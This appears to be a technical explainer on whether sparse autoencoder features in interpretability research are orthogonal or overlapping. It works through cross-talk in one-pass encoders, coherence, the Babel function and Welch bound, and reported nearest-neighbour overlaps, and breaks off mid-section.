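# Orthogonal or Correlated Features in Sparse Autoencoders

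## What is a sparse autoencoder, and when are two of its features correlated?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each item stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic text or the Byzantine Empire. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside neural networks, began using the method widely in 2023. They disagree about whether the items should be at right angles to one another as far as possible, or closer together when they represent related concepts.

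### Activations, directions and superposition

When a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of m numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). One can treat the activation as an arrow from the origin in m-dimensional space. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google on which researchers often test sparse autoencoders, m is 2,304.

The individual numbers in an activation are poor units of analysis because one number often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used directions instead. In their account, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts in the input, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A concept's strength can be a complicated function of the text, but the activation is a linear function of the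 strengths. A later layer can then detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. Multiplying by a weight matrix computes dot products of this kind.

A language model presumably uses far more than 2,304 concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Overlap here means the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is zero at a right angle and one when they coincide. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present on most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and spaced them like the corners of a pentagon. Overlap makes one active concept look like a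 faint presence of its neighbours, but this causes little error if few concepts are active at once. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that neurons can respond to several things for other reasons too.

An m-dimensional space holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions, because such directions are linearly independent, so more than m concepts can't all have exactly orthogonal directions. Near-orthogonality is much easier to get, since two random directions are usually almost orthogonal when m is large. If we rotate the space until the first of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, their cosine is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its m coordinates add up to one and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m, and a typical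 cosine has a size of about 1/√m. For m = 2,304, that is 1/48, or about 0.02.

The largest overlap we should expect among the 134 million pairs of 16,384 random directions is only about 0.12, which is fairly harmless. If we allow overlaps up to 0.2, a standard probability bound implies that there is room for about ten billion directions. A network could therefore keep a great many concepts nearly orthogonal, but these calculations don't show whether any network does.

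*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) turns the whole picture into a definition. An activation x satisfies the linear representation hypothesis if x = Dz, where D is a dictionary of p directions of length one, z is a list of p coefficients, and three conditions hold:

- Overcompleteness: there are far more directions than dimensions (p ≫ m).
- Quasi-orthogonality: |DᵢᵀDⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different directions, with ε small.
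- Sparsity: at most k of the coefficients are non-zero, with k ≪ p.

The definition doesn't specify ε, so the chance figure of 1/√m is a useful yardstick for "nearly". Barez and colleagues use the same term for a looser claim, that a direction can represent a concept and that one can measure or change the concept along it, with no condition on angles. A model whose weekday directions are close together would satisfy the looser claim but not the three-part definition. The debate over orthogonality in SAEs is almost entirely about the second condition, and evidence against that condition doesn't refute the idea that concepts are represented as directions.

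### The autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. A sparse autoencoder can have a middle layer wider than the input, but it limits how many of that layer's units can be non-zero at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition in *Position* that a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts, while a single sentence or image usually contains very few.

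The standard design has two equations:

z = σ(Wᵀ(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, W and b are the encoder's weights and biases, and c is an offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back at the end. The product with Wᵀ gives every feature a score. The sparsifier σ turns most of the scores into zeros, which leaves the code z. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary D, whose columns are the features' directions, to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise

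‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z) + αA

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalises codes that are not sparse, and A is an auxiliary term that some designs add to reactivate features that have stopped firing. Designers also constrain each column of D to length one. Otherwise, training could lower a penalty on activation size by shrinking every activation and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making the codes any sparser.

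Most of the variety among SAEs lies in σ. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe three existing choices and add the fourth:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and relies on a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) to thin out the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each feature.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores on each input.
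- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs get more active features than others.

The L1 penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, and Barez and colleagues report that the ReLU version now serves mainly as a baseline. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Gemma 2 2B and kept 16, 32 or 64 features active per token. At 32, one feature in 512 is active. With BatchTopK, these counts are only averages, and in one of their models some inputs activated a single feature and others more than 80.

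In all four, one matrix multiplication scores every feature, and the sparsifier then selects all the active features in a single pass. This shared design matters more for the question of angles than the differences do, because no feature's score accounts for the part of the input that another feature has already explained. Overlap between directions can therefore add cross-talk to the scores. An SAE that works this way is called shallow. Classical sparse coding, from which the method descends, instead searches for the best code for each input separately, which is too slow for the volume of activations a language model produces.

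A feature here is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a concept. Researchers usually check by collecting the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and looking for what they share, often using a language model to read them. Peng and colleagues list one feature that fires on mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, which is decent evidence that it represents a concept rather than a word.

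### Overlap and co-activation

"Correlated features" can mean that two features have similar directions, or that they tend to fire on the same inputs. The overlaps between directions are a property of the dictionary D, and are the entries of DᵀD. Co-activations are a property of the codes, and are the entries of ZᵀZ, where Z is the matrix whose rows are the codes of n inputs. DᵀD and ZᵀZ need not be similar.

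Features that fire often or strongly have large entries in ZᵀZ with almost any partner, so it is more informative to compare how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance. If two features each fire on 5% of tokens and are independent, they will fire together on about 0.25% of tokens. A much higher rate means they are positively correlated, and a rate near zero means they exclude each other.

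| | Often active together | Rarely or never active together |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | Two near-copies of the same feature | "Monday" and "Tuesday" |
| **Overlap near zero** | "French text" and "football", in a corpus full of French match reports | "Computer code" and "soup recipes" |

The two senses of "correlated" agree in the top-left cell. Duplicated features have high cosine similarity, and Barez and colleagues suggest co-activation as a second check because such features tend to fire together.

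Weekdays are the most common source of confusion. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds the days of the week arranged roughly in a circle, with some structure outside its plane. If seven directions were spaced evenly around a flat circle, neighbouring days would have an overlap of 0.62, about thirty times the chance figure for Gemma 2 2B, even though no token is both "Monday" and "Tuesday". Days three steps apart would have an overlap of −0.90, so related features could even point in nearly opposite directions.

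Concepts can also occur together when their directions are orthogonal. *A is for Absorption* (2024) constructs an example in which the directions are at exact right angles and one concept appears only when another does. So how often two features fire together is not evidence about the angle between them, and a low cosine between two features does not show that the concepts behind them are independent in the data.

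### Coherence and the Babel function

To compare whole dictionaries, researchers need to boil the table of overlaps down to a number or a curve. The simplest summary is the coherence, the largest absolute overlap between any two directions:

μ(D) = max |DᵢᵀDⱼ| over all pairs i ≠ j

The Babel function looks at groups. For a given r, it is the largest total overlap that any one direction has with r others:

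μ₁(r) = max Σ |DᵢᵀDⱼ|, with the sum running over the i in a set S of r directions and the maximum over all such sets S and all j outside S

The Babel function μ₁(r) equals the coherence at r = 1, but the two can differ at larger r. Suppose a dictionary has three directions, D₁ = (1, 0, 0), D₂ = (0, 1, 0) and D₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The overlaps are 0 between D₁ and D₂, 0.6 between D₁ and D₃, and 0.8 between D₂ and D₃, so the coherence is 0.8. Each direction's overlaps with the other two sum to 0.6 for D₁, 0.8 for D₂ and 1.4 for D₃. μ₁(2) is the largest of these sums, 1.4.

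If the third direction is instead (0, 0.8, 0.6), its overlap with D₁ falls to zero and its overlap with D₂ stays at 0.8. The coherence is unchanged, but μ₁(2) drops from 1.4 to 0.8. This drop reflects a real difference between the two dictionaries. In the first, D₃ equals 0.6 D₁ + 0.8 D₂ exactly, while in the second, D₃ has a component that no combination of D₁ and D₂ can produce.

A single large overlap can make the coherence high even when nearly all the others are small. One duplicated pair among 16,384 features is enough to push it to almost 1. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses the Babel function for roughly this reason. The Babel function reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it also reports the worst direction in the dictionary, not a typical one.

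Both measures depend only on D, not on which features fire together. Costa and colleagues therefore also compute the Babel function using only features that are active on the same input. The two versions can have quite different values for the same SAE, because a dictionary may contain many features that point in similar directions but never fire together.

### Two opposed complaints

Costa and colleagues argue that shallow SAEs make their features too orthogonal. They trained several on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and concluded that an encoder that picks all its features at once favours nearly orthogonal dictionaries and so has trouble extracting concepts whose directions are close together. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a companion paper, makes the stronger claim that standard SAEs impose near-orthogonality on the whole dictionary, whatever the structure of the concepts.

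Other researchers think features overlap too much and try to reduce the overlap during training. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between features to reduce absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one, and composition, in which independent concepts merge into one feature. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a similar penalty to a TopK SAE, based on the squared pairwise overlaps in the decoder. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) repeats a more theoretical concern from earlier work, that an activation has infinitely many decompositions and, without near-orthogonality, an SAE may settle on one that misses the true features.

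These complaints concern different failures, so they don't contradict each other. Costa and colleagues worry that when two concepts have close directions in the network, the SAE fails to represent them as close. Korznikov and colleagues worry that the SAE blends or splits features wrongly, whatever the angles in the network were. The same dictionary could in principle do both, forcing "Monday" and "Tuesday" apart while mixing "animal" into "dog".

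## Why would an encoder that works in one pass favour orthogonal features?

When two active features of a shallow SAE overlap, each one's score includes some of the other's contribution, so the reconstruction overshoots. Training can correct this by rotating the two directions apart, which would explain the near-orthogonal dictionaries that Costa and colleagues reported. It can also correct the overshoot in ways that leave the directions unchanged, and a two-dimensional example is enough to compare these options.

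### Cross-talk between two features

Suppose two concepts have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.6. An input contains both concepts at strength 1, so the activation is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8) and the correct code is (1, 1).

The simplest encoder reuses the decoder's directions to compute its scores, so that W = D. Researchers call such an encoder tied. With no bias and no offset, the scores are:

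d₁ᵀx = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6

d₂ᵀx = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6

Each score is 0.6 too high because of cross-talk, which equals the overlap times the other feature's strength. The decoder turns the code (1.6, 1.6) into 1.6x, which is 60% too long. The squared error is 1.152, or 36% of the squared length of x.

Cross-talk can also activate a feature whose concept is absent. If the input contains only the second concept, the first feature scores 0.6 and the second scores 1. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would drop the 0.6, but a plain ReLU with no bias would keep it.

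### Four ways to remove it

One remedy is to make the directions orthogonal. If training moves d₂ to (0, 1), the scores for x become 1.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction is exact. But the second feature no longer represents the second concept. When that concept occurs alone, the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and both features fire, at 0.6 and 0.8. The SAE now uses two features for one concept, and this problem doesn't show up in the reconstruction error because the reconstruction is still perfect.

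The other three remedies keep d₁ and d₂ in the decoder and change only the encoder. A bias of −0.6 subtracts the cross-talk from each score. A gain of 0.625 shrinks each score from 1.6 to 1. The last remedy gives each feature its own encoder vector, w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), so that w₁ has a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, and w₂ the reverse. The codes after a ReLU are:

| Encoder | Both concepts at strength 1 | First concept alone | Strengths 2 and 1 |
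|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct code* | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Tied | (1.6, 1.6) | (1, 0.6) | (2.6, 2.2) |
| Tied, bias −0.6 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (2, 1.6) |
| Tied, gain 0.625 | (1, 1) | (0.625, 0.375) | (1.625, 1.375) |
| Separate vectors | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |

The bias and the gain are constants, but cross-talk varies with the input, so they are correct only for the input we tuned them to. The bias does set the second feature to zero when its concept is absent, but it also cuts the first from 1 to 0.4.

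Separate vectors are exact for every mixture of the two concepts, but not once we add a third direction. Take d₃ = (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to d₂ and overlaps d₁ by 0.8. The vector w₁ would now need a dot product of zero with both d₂ and d₃. Since these two span the plane, only the zero vector qualifies, and it can't detect d₁. If we keep w₁ = (1, −0.75), the third concept alone gives feature 1 a score of 1.25. For inputs that contain only the first and third concepts, w₁ should instead be (1, 1.33), but the encoder has one vector per feature and must use it on all inputs. An SAE with 16,384 features on 2,304-dimensional activations has the same problem on a much larger scale.

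### The general conditions

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, derive all four remedies from one equation. Write the activation as x = Dz + r, where r is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and substitute this into the encoder's formula for an active feature i, zᵢ = wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. The result is:

0 = (wᵢᵀdᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢᵀdⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢᵀr, with the sum running over the other active features

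The first term is the error in the feature's response to its own direction, and the second is the cross-talk from other features. The third is the bias, and the fourth is what the encoder vector picks up from the residual. The four terms must sum to zero on every input where the feature fires.

To get further, Costa and Tolooshams hold the support S fixed and assume that the code is the best one for that support in the least-squares sense. The residual is then orthogonal to every active direction. In a tied encoder with unit-length directions and no bias, every term except the cross-talk vanishes, so the cross-talk has to vanish as well:

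(D_SᵀD_S − I) z_S = 0

Here D_S and z_S are the dictionary and the code restricted to the active features, and I is the identity matrix. If only two features are active, the condition forces their overlap to be zero. With more, a single input forces only the total cross-talk on each feature to be zero, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel. For example, four equally active features can satisfy the condition with overlaps of 0.3 and −0.3. But if the activations vary enough across inputs, no fixed set of non-zero overlaps will cancel every time, so the active directions must be orthogonal.

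Strictly, this conclusion requires many inputs that activate the same set of features, and an exact set of 40 features out of 16,384 will rarely occur twice. We can fix the argument by pooling all the inputs on which feature i fires. The equation for feature i holds on each of them, whatever else is active, so if these inputs vary enough, feature i must be orthogonal to every feature it ever fires with. A large SAE has more features than dimensions, so it can satisfy this only approximately.

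Costa and Tolooshams also work out what a single training step does to two active features in the same tied setting. They take one input, make a gradient step of size η on half the squared error, and rescale the directions to length one. To first order in η, the overlap ρ changes as follows:

ρ_new = ρ − 2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖²

A small step therefore moves the overlap towards zero, whether it starts positive or negative. In the example, both activations are 1.6, the squared norm is 2.048, and a step of 0.01 lowers the overlap from 0.60 to about 0.57. The reconstruction is too long, but the directions can't shrink to correct this because their length is fixed. The step turns them away from x instead, and because they lie on opposite sides of x, the angle between them widens. If we kept training on this one input, each direction would turn by about 18 degrees, until the two were orthogonal.

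For two features with the same activation z, the overlap ρ changes by −4ηz²ρ(1 − ρ). This change is largest at an overlap of 0.5 and tiny for near-copies, so the mechanism does little to remove duplicated features. If two features have identical directions and activations, the gradient doesn't separate them at all.

The fixed length matters too, because without it, Costa and Tolooshams find that a step is sure to reduce a positive overlap ρ only if the squared lengths of the two directions add up to more than 2/(1 + ρ). For an overlap of 0.6, the limit is 1.25, or 0.625 each if the lengths are equal. This matches the gain in the example, since a tied direction of length n scales the activation by n in both the encoder and the decoder, giving an effective gain of n². Once the directions are short enough to compensate for the cross-talk, training no longer pushes them apart.

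The gradient result covers only one input, two active features and a step too small to change which features are active. It doesn't cover larger sets of active features, batches of inputs or the adaptive optimisers people use in practice, although Costa and Tolooshams saw the same tendency in SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

### Which pairs does training push apart?

Both results concern features that fire together, and neither explains why training would separate features that never do. The claim in *From Flat to Hierarchical* was much broader, covering the whole dictionary. The theory predicts that training pushes apart "animal" and "dog", which are often active on the same token, but not "Monday" and "Tuesday" if they never fire together.

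That "if" matters because the support in the theory is the set of features the SAE activates, and cross-talk can activate a feature whose concept is absent. Suppose the input contains only the second concept and the sparsifier keeps both scores, 0.6 and 1. The two features are then active together, and the gradient pushes them apart about a third as strongly as it does when both concepts are present. So a tied SAE could still separate "Monday" from "Tuesday" if its sparsifier keeps these false activations, which is more likely with a large k than with a small one.

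The formulas for the bias and the gain show how an encoder can relieve the pressure. For a tied encoder with a bias, Costa and Tolooshams obtain:

bᵢ = −Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ E[zⱼ | i active]

The bias cancels the average cross-talk over the inputs on which feature i fires. If the second concept accompanies the first on half of those inputs, always at strength 1, the average is 0.3. A bias of −0.3 then gives the first feature an activation of 1.3 when the concepts occur together and 0.7 when it is alone, so it is wrong both times. For a tied encoder with a gain αᵢ and no bias, the formula is:

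αᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ E[zⱼ | i active] / E[zᵢ | i active])

Positive cross-talk makes the gain less than one, and negative cross-talk makes it greater than one. When both concepts are always present at strength 1, the formula gives 1/1.6 = 0.625 again.

With separate encoder vectors, the ideal encoder for a fixed support is W_S = D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹. This gives (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) for the two directions in the example. The ideal encoder differs between supports, so a shared encoder cannot be ideal for all of them. Costa and Tolooshams predict that a shared encoder will keep wᵢᵀdⱼ small for pairs that often fire strongly together, even if their decoder directions overlap.

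This weakens the case against ordinary SAEs. The standard design has a free bias and encoder matrix, so it can compensate for much of the cross-talk without orthogonal directions. The pressure toward orthogonality is clearest in the tied, bias-free model, which few people use for interpretability. Even the shallow SAEs that Costa and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had separate encoder weights, so the tied theory can't fully explain the near-orthogonality they observed.

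### Does one-pass selection require low coherence?

So far we have assumed that the active features are known. An older argument, from sparse coding theory, is about whether the encoder can find them.

Let k features be active, with strengths between z_min and z_max, in a dictionary with coherence μ. In the worst case, the cross-talk from the other k − 1 active features all works against the weakest one, so its score in a tied encoder is at least z_min − (k − 1)μz_max. An inactive feature can receive cross-talk from all k, so its score is at most kμz_max. Taking the k largest scores is certain to find the right features if the first number exceeds the second, which means:

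μ < z_min / ((2k − 1) z_max)

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a version with a slightly stricter condition, using 2k in place of 2k − 1. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) shows that any noise in the activation tightens the condition further. Makhzani and Frey reasoned that if a trained autoencoder reconstructs its inputs well, its one-pass selection must be finding the right features, so its dictionary must have low coherence. Costa and colleagues base their argument against shallow SAEs on the same guarantee.

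I think the inference fails, because low coherence is sufficient for correct selection and nobody has shown that it is necessary.

The three directions in the plane show why. Their coherence is 0.8, and for two equally active features the guarantee applies only below 0.33. Yet when the first two concepts are present, the scores are 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8, and the encoder selects the right pair. When the second and third are present, the scores are 1.4, 1 and 1. Feature 1 scores highest even though its concept is absent, because its direction lies between the two active ones. High coherence makes such failures possible on some inputs, and how much they matter depends on how common those inputs are.

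There is also a limit on how low the coherence of a large dictionary can go. The p × p matrix of overlaps DᵀD has ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most m. Its eigenvalues add up to p, and at most m of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least p²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of the matrix's entries. If we subtract the p ones on the diagonal and divide by the p(p − 1) remaining entries, we find that the average squared overlap is at least (p − m)/(m(p − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of this average:

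μ ≥ √((p − m) / (m(p − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. We can compare it with the guarantee for several sizes of SAE, on the generous assumption that all active features are equally strong:

| Activations | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Coherence must be below | Lowest possible coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 16 | 0.032 | 0.019 |
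| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 32 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 65,536 | 40 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | 40 | 0.013 | 0.035 |

In the last three rows, no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. With 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, the condition becomes impossible to meet once 25 or more features are active. In the first two rows, the bound doesn't rule out meeting the condition, but a real dictionary is unlikely to do so. We would expect 16,384 random directions to have a coherence of 0.12, which is low enough for the guarantee only if at most four features are active. Unequal activations tighten the condition further. If the strongest activation is ten times the weakest, the permitted coherence is ten times lower. Practically no SAE on a language model can therefore meet the condition, so the fairly good reconstructions these SAEs produce can't be evidence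 that they meet it.

By the same calculation, 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0205, compared with 0.0208 for random directions. Pressure towards orthogonality can therefore hardly make a dictionary this large more orthogonal on average than a random one. Training can still change which features overlap, for example by reducing overlap between features that fire together and allowing more between features that don't.

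### What happens on typical inputs

The worst case assumes that all the cross-talk on a feature has the same sign. If the signs are random, most of it cancels. Suppose 40 of 65,536 random directions in Gemma's space are active at strength 1. The cross-talk on each feature is a sum of about 40 overlaps with a typical size of 0.021, so its typical size is 0.021 × √40, or 0.13. The highest score among the inactive features will be about 0.57, and the lowest among the active ones about 0.72. A single pass will usually select the right 40, even though the worst-case guarantee fails by a wide margin. It would more often than not miss a feature half as strong as the others.

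Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, proved that one-pass thresholding finds the right set of active features with high probability when that set is uniformly random, even if k is much larger than √m. The worst-case guarantee, for overlaps of chance size, holds only for k up to about half of √m. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, proved a similar result for a ReLU layer whose encoder vectors are close to the true directions. The layer's bias is proportional to the product of the coherence, the number of active features and their average strength, so the bias acts as a threshold set to the expected cross-talk.

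These theorems assume that the active concepts are a roughly random selection, but related concepts tend to occur together in a text. Suppose ten of the 40 active features belong to a family whose members overlap by 0.3. Each active member gets a score of about 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. An inactive member gets 10 × 0.3 = 3, while an active feature outside the family gets about 1. A TopK encoder would therefore select inactive members of the family before active features outside it. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends the average-case theory to concepts that differ in how often they occur, but the difficulty in this example comes from which concepts occur together.

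One-pass selection is therefore most likely to go wrong when overlapping features fire together, which is also when the gradient of a tied SAE pushes directions apart. An encoder could avoid much of this problem by subtracting each feature's contribution before choosing the next, as Matching Pursuit does.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE's encoder may predict a worse code than classical sparse coding would find by searching. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this difference the amortisation gap in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is complex enough and adequately trained.

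O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't recover every sparse code when the number of concepts, p, exceeds the number of dimensions, m, even if the activations contain enough information to do so. The proof needs only inputs with one or two active concepts. If wᵢᵀdⱼ is positive for two different concepts i and j, feature i activates falsely when concept j occurs alone. A negative value is harmless in that case, because the ReLU sets feature i's negative score to zero, but it lowers feature i's activation when both concepts occur. In the example, w₂ᵀd₃ is −0.75, which cuts feature 2 from 1 to 0.25 when the second and third concepts occur together. Every cross term must therefore be zero, which makes WᵀD the p × p identity matrix, with rank p. But the activations have only m dimensions, so the rank of WᵀD is at most m, which is less than p.

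The theorem is about exact recovery of all sparse codes, so it is compatible with the results of Arora, Rangamani and their colleagues, which guarantee success on most inputs from a suitable random distribution. It holds for every overcomplete dictionary, whatever the angles between its features, so it doesn't by itself imply a preference for orthogonal features.

A one-pass encoder can favour orthogonal features because an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together. Training evaluates a dictionary by how well the SAE reconstructs activations from the codes its own encoder produces. A dictionary that matches the concepts but is hard to encode can therefore give a larger error than a less accurate one that is easy to encode. With a tied encoder, the true directions d₁ and d₂ give a squared error of 1.152 on x, and the orthogonal pair gives zero. A method that searched for its codes would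 reconstruct x exactly from either pair, and the true pair would have the advantage of needing only one feature when one concept is present.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. To score the codes, they matched each learned feature to a true concept and averaged the correlations between their activations. When they supplied the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and sparse coding, which optimises the code separately for each input, did better still. When the methods had to learn the dictionary as well, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the directions. In a larger test with 1,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, where the encoders learned from the true codes, the advantage of a hidden layer grew slightly.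 The synthetic concepts were independent, so these experiments don't measure the gap for concepts that occur together. They also didn't include TopK or JumpReLU encoders.

One result from O'Neill and colleagues points away from the idea that one-pass encoders produce unusually orthogonal dictionaries. They report that on the synthetic data, sparse coding, which has no encoder, learned nearly orthogonal directions, while the SAEs learned strongly overlapping ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they didn't fix the lengths of the directions in this comparison, and they judged the sparse-coding overlaps after a softmax, which exaggerates the largest entries. Sixteen directions in eight dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.26, so they can't be nearly orthogonal in the usual sense. The SAEs' overlaps also shrank when the researchers fixed the lengths, as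 expected if fixing the lengths helps push directions apart.

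## Are the features of trained autoencoders in fact nearly orthogonal?

The features of trained autoencoders are mostly not nearly orthogonal. In shallow SAEs trained on language models, a feature's nearest neighbour overlaps it by 0.33 to 0.55 on average, compared with less than 0.1 for random directions. Costa and colleagues compared shallow SAEs with MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time, and found that the shallow SAEs learned dictionaries with less overlap. Whether features that fire together are orthogonal depends on the encoder, and in commonly used SAEs, many are not.

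### Babel scores on digits and images

The main evidence for an orthogonality bias comes from experiments on MNIST. Costa and colleagues trained four shallow SAEs (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and MP-SAE, which subtracts each selected feature from the input before choosing the next. Each model had 1,000 features, about ten of them active per image. The researchers compared Babel scores over the whole dictionary and over the features that fire on the same image.

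MP-SAE's dictionary had higher Babel scores than any shallow SAE's, but the features it selected for an image overlapped less. The shallow SAEs ranked in the same order on both measures, with ReLU the most coherent and TopK the least. Costa and colleagues suggest that a shallow SAE with a more coherent dictionary cannot avoid selecting more overlapping features.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports the same contrast on four vision models: SigLIP and CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and ViT, an image classifier. The SAEs worked on each model's final layer and had 25 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. Again the shallow dictionaries had lower Babel scores than MP-SAE's as a whole, and higher ones among features that fire together. (One sentence in the appendix of the MNIST paper states the vision result the other way round,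 but the caption of the figure it describes and the companion paper both contradict it.)

The comparison doesn't show that shallow SAEs make the whole dictionary nearly orthogonal, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* claims, because their scores can be lower than MP-SAE's and still be high. MP-SAE can also keep similar features with little penalty. Once it has selected a feature and subtracted its contribution, a near-copy of that feature scores close to zero on what remains, so the two rarely fire together. Eleven near-copies are enough to raise μ₁(10) to almost 10, so the gap between the two kinds of SAE may come from MP-SAE keeping near-copies as much as from any pressure toward orthogonality in the shallow SAEs.

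On MNIST, the ReLU SAE learned features that look like whole digits, while the other three shallow SAEs learned pen strokes. Two whole digits usually cover many of the same pixels, so it is unsurprising that the ReLU features overlap more. All four encoders select their features in a single pass, so that can't explain why their dictionaries differ in coherence.

### How close is the nearest neighbour?

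The clearest evidence against near-orthogonality comes from a paper that wanted more of it. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs as baselines for OrtSAE, their version with a penalty on overlap. Each SAE had 65,536 features, about 70 of them active per token. For every feature, they found the largest cosine with any other feature, and they averaged these values over the dictionary. The results for layer 20 of two language models were:

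| Model | ReLU | BatchTopK | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.549 | 0.354 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.517 | 0.327 | 0.07 |

We can derive the last column from the number of features and dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/48. Each direction is compared with 65,535 others, so the cosine with its nearest neighbour is the largest of 65,535 draws. That averages about 4.3 standard deviations, or 4.3/48 = 0.09. Llama 3 8B has 4,096-dimensional activations, so its chance level is 4.3/64, or 0.07.

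The average for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma is therefore 17 standard deviations away from a right angle. It corresponds to 69 degrees, compared with 85 degrees for random directions and 57 degrees for the ReLU SAE. OrtSAE brought the average down to 0.112 on the same layer, so lack of room doesn't explain the overlap. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries from small to large, reached 0.148 without any penalty on overlap. All of these encoders work in one pass, yet their averages range from 0.11 to 0.55, so we can predict very little about how close the features will be from one-pass selection alone.

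These averages could be misleading for three reasons. First, very different distributions can have the same average. A value of 0.354 could mean that almost every feature has a moderately close neighbour, or that 29% of the features have an exact copy and the rest are at the chance level.

The size of the dictionary can also affect how close the features are to orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, while the number of features in the model is unknown. If an SAE has more features than there are concepts, some features will have to share a concept, and their directions will probably be close whatever the network's own geometry is.

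Finally, the chance level assumes that features can point anywhere. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and training is unlikely to put features where activations hardly vary. Random directions confined to a subspace of about 140 dimensions would have the same nearest-neighbour average as the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, so the average doesn't show that related concepts form clusters. But under any of these explanations, the dictionary still isn't nearly orthogonal in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, which limits the overlap between every pair of features.

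Directions can be arranged to overlap less than random ones do. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of concepts in the vision model DINO, used an optimiser to spread 32,000 directions as far apart as possible in 768 dimensions. The largest overlap was 0.066, compared with about 0.22 for random directions and a Welch bound of 0.036 for a dictionary of that size. A training process that strongly favoured orthogonality could therefore reduce the largest overlaps well below chance, but SAE training doesn't seem to do this. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared released SAE dictionaries from five model families with random directions and concluded that the dictionaries are not near the theoretical floor.

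### Weighting overlap by use

Nearest-neighbour cosines treat all pairs alike, but a large overlap between two features that never fire together has no effect on any reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams therefore define the effective interference between features i and j as a product of three factors:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

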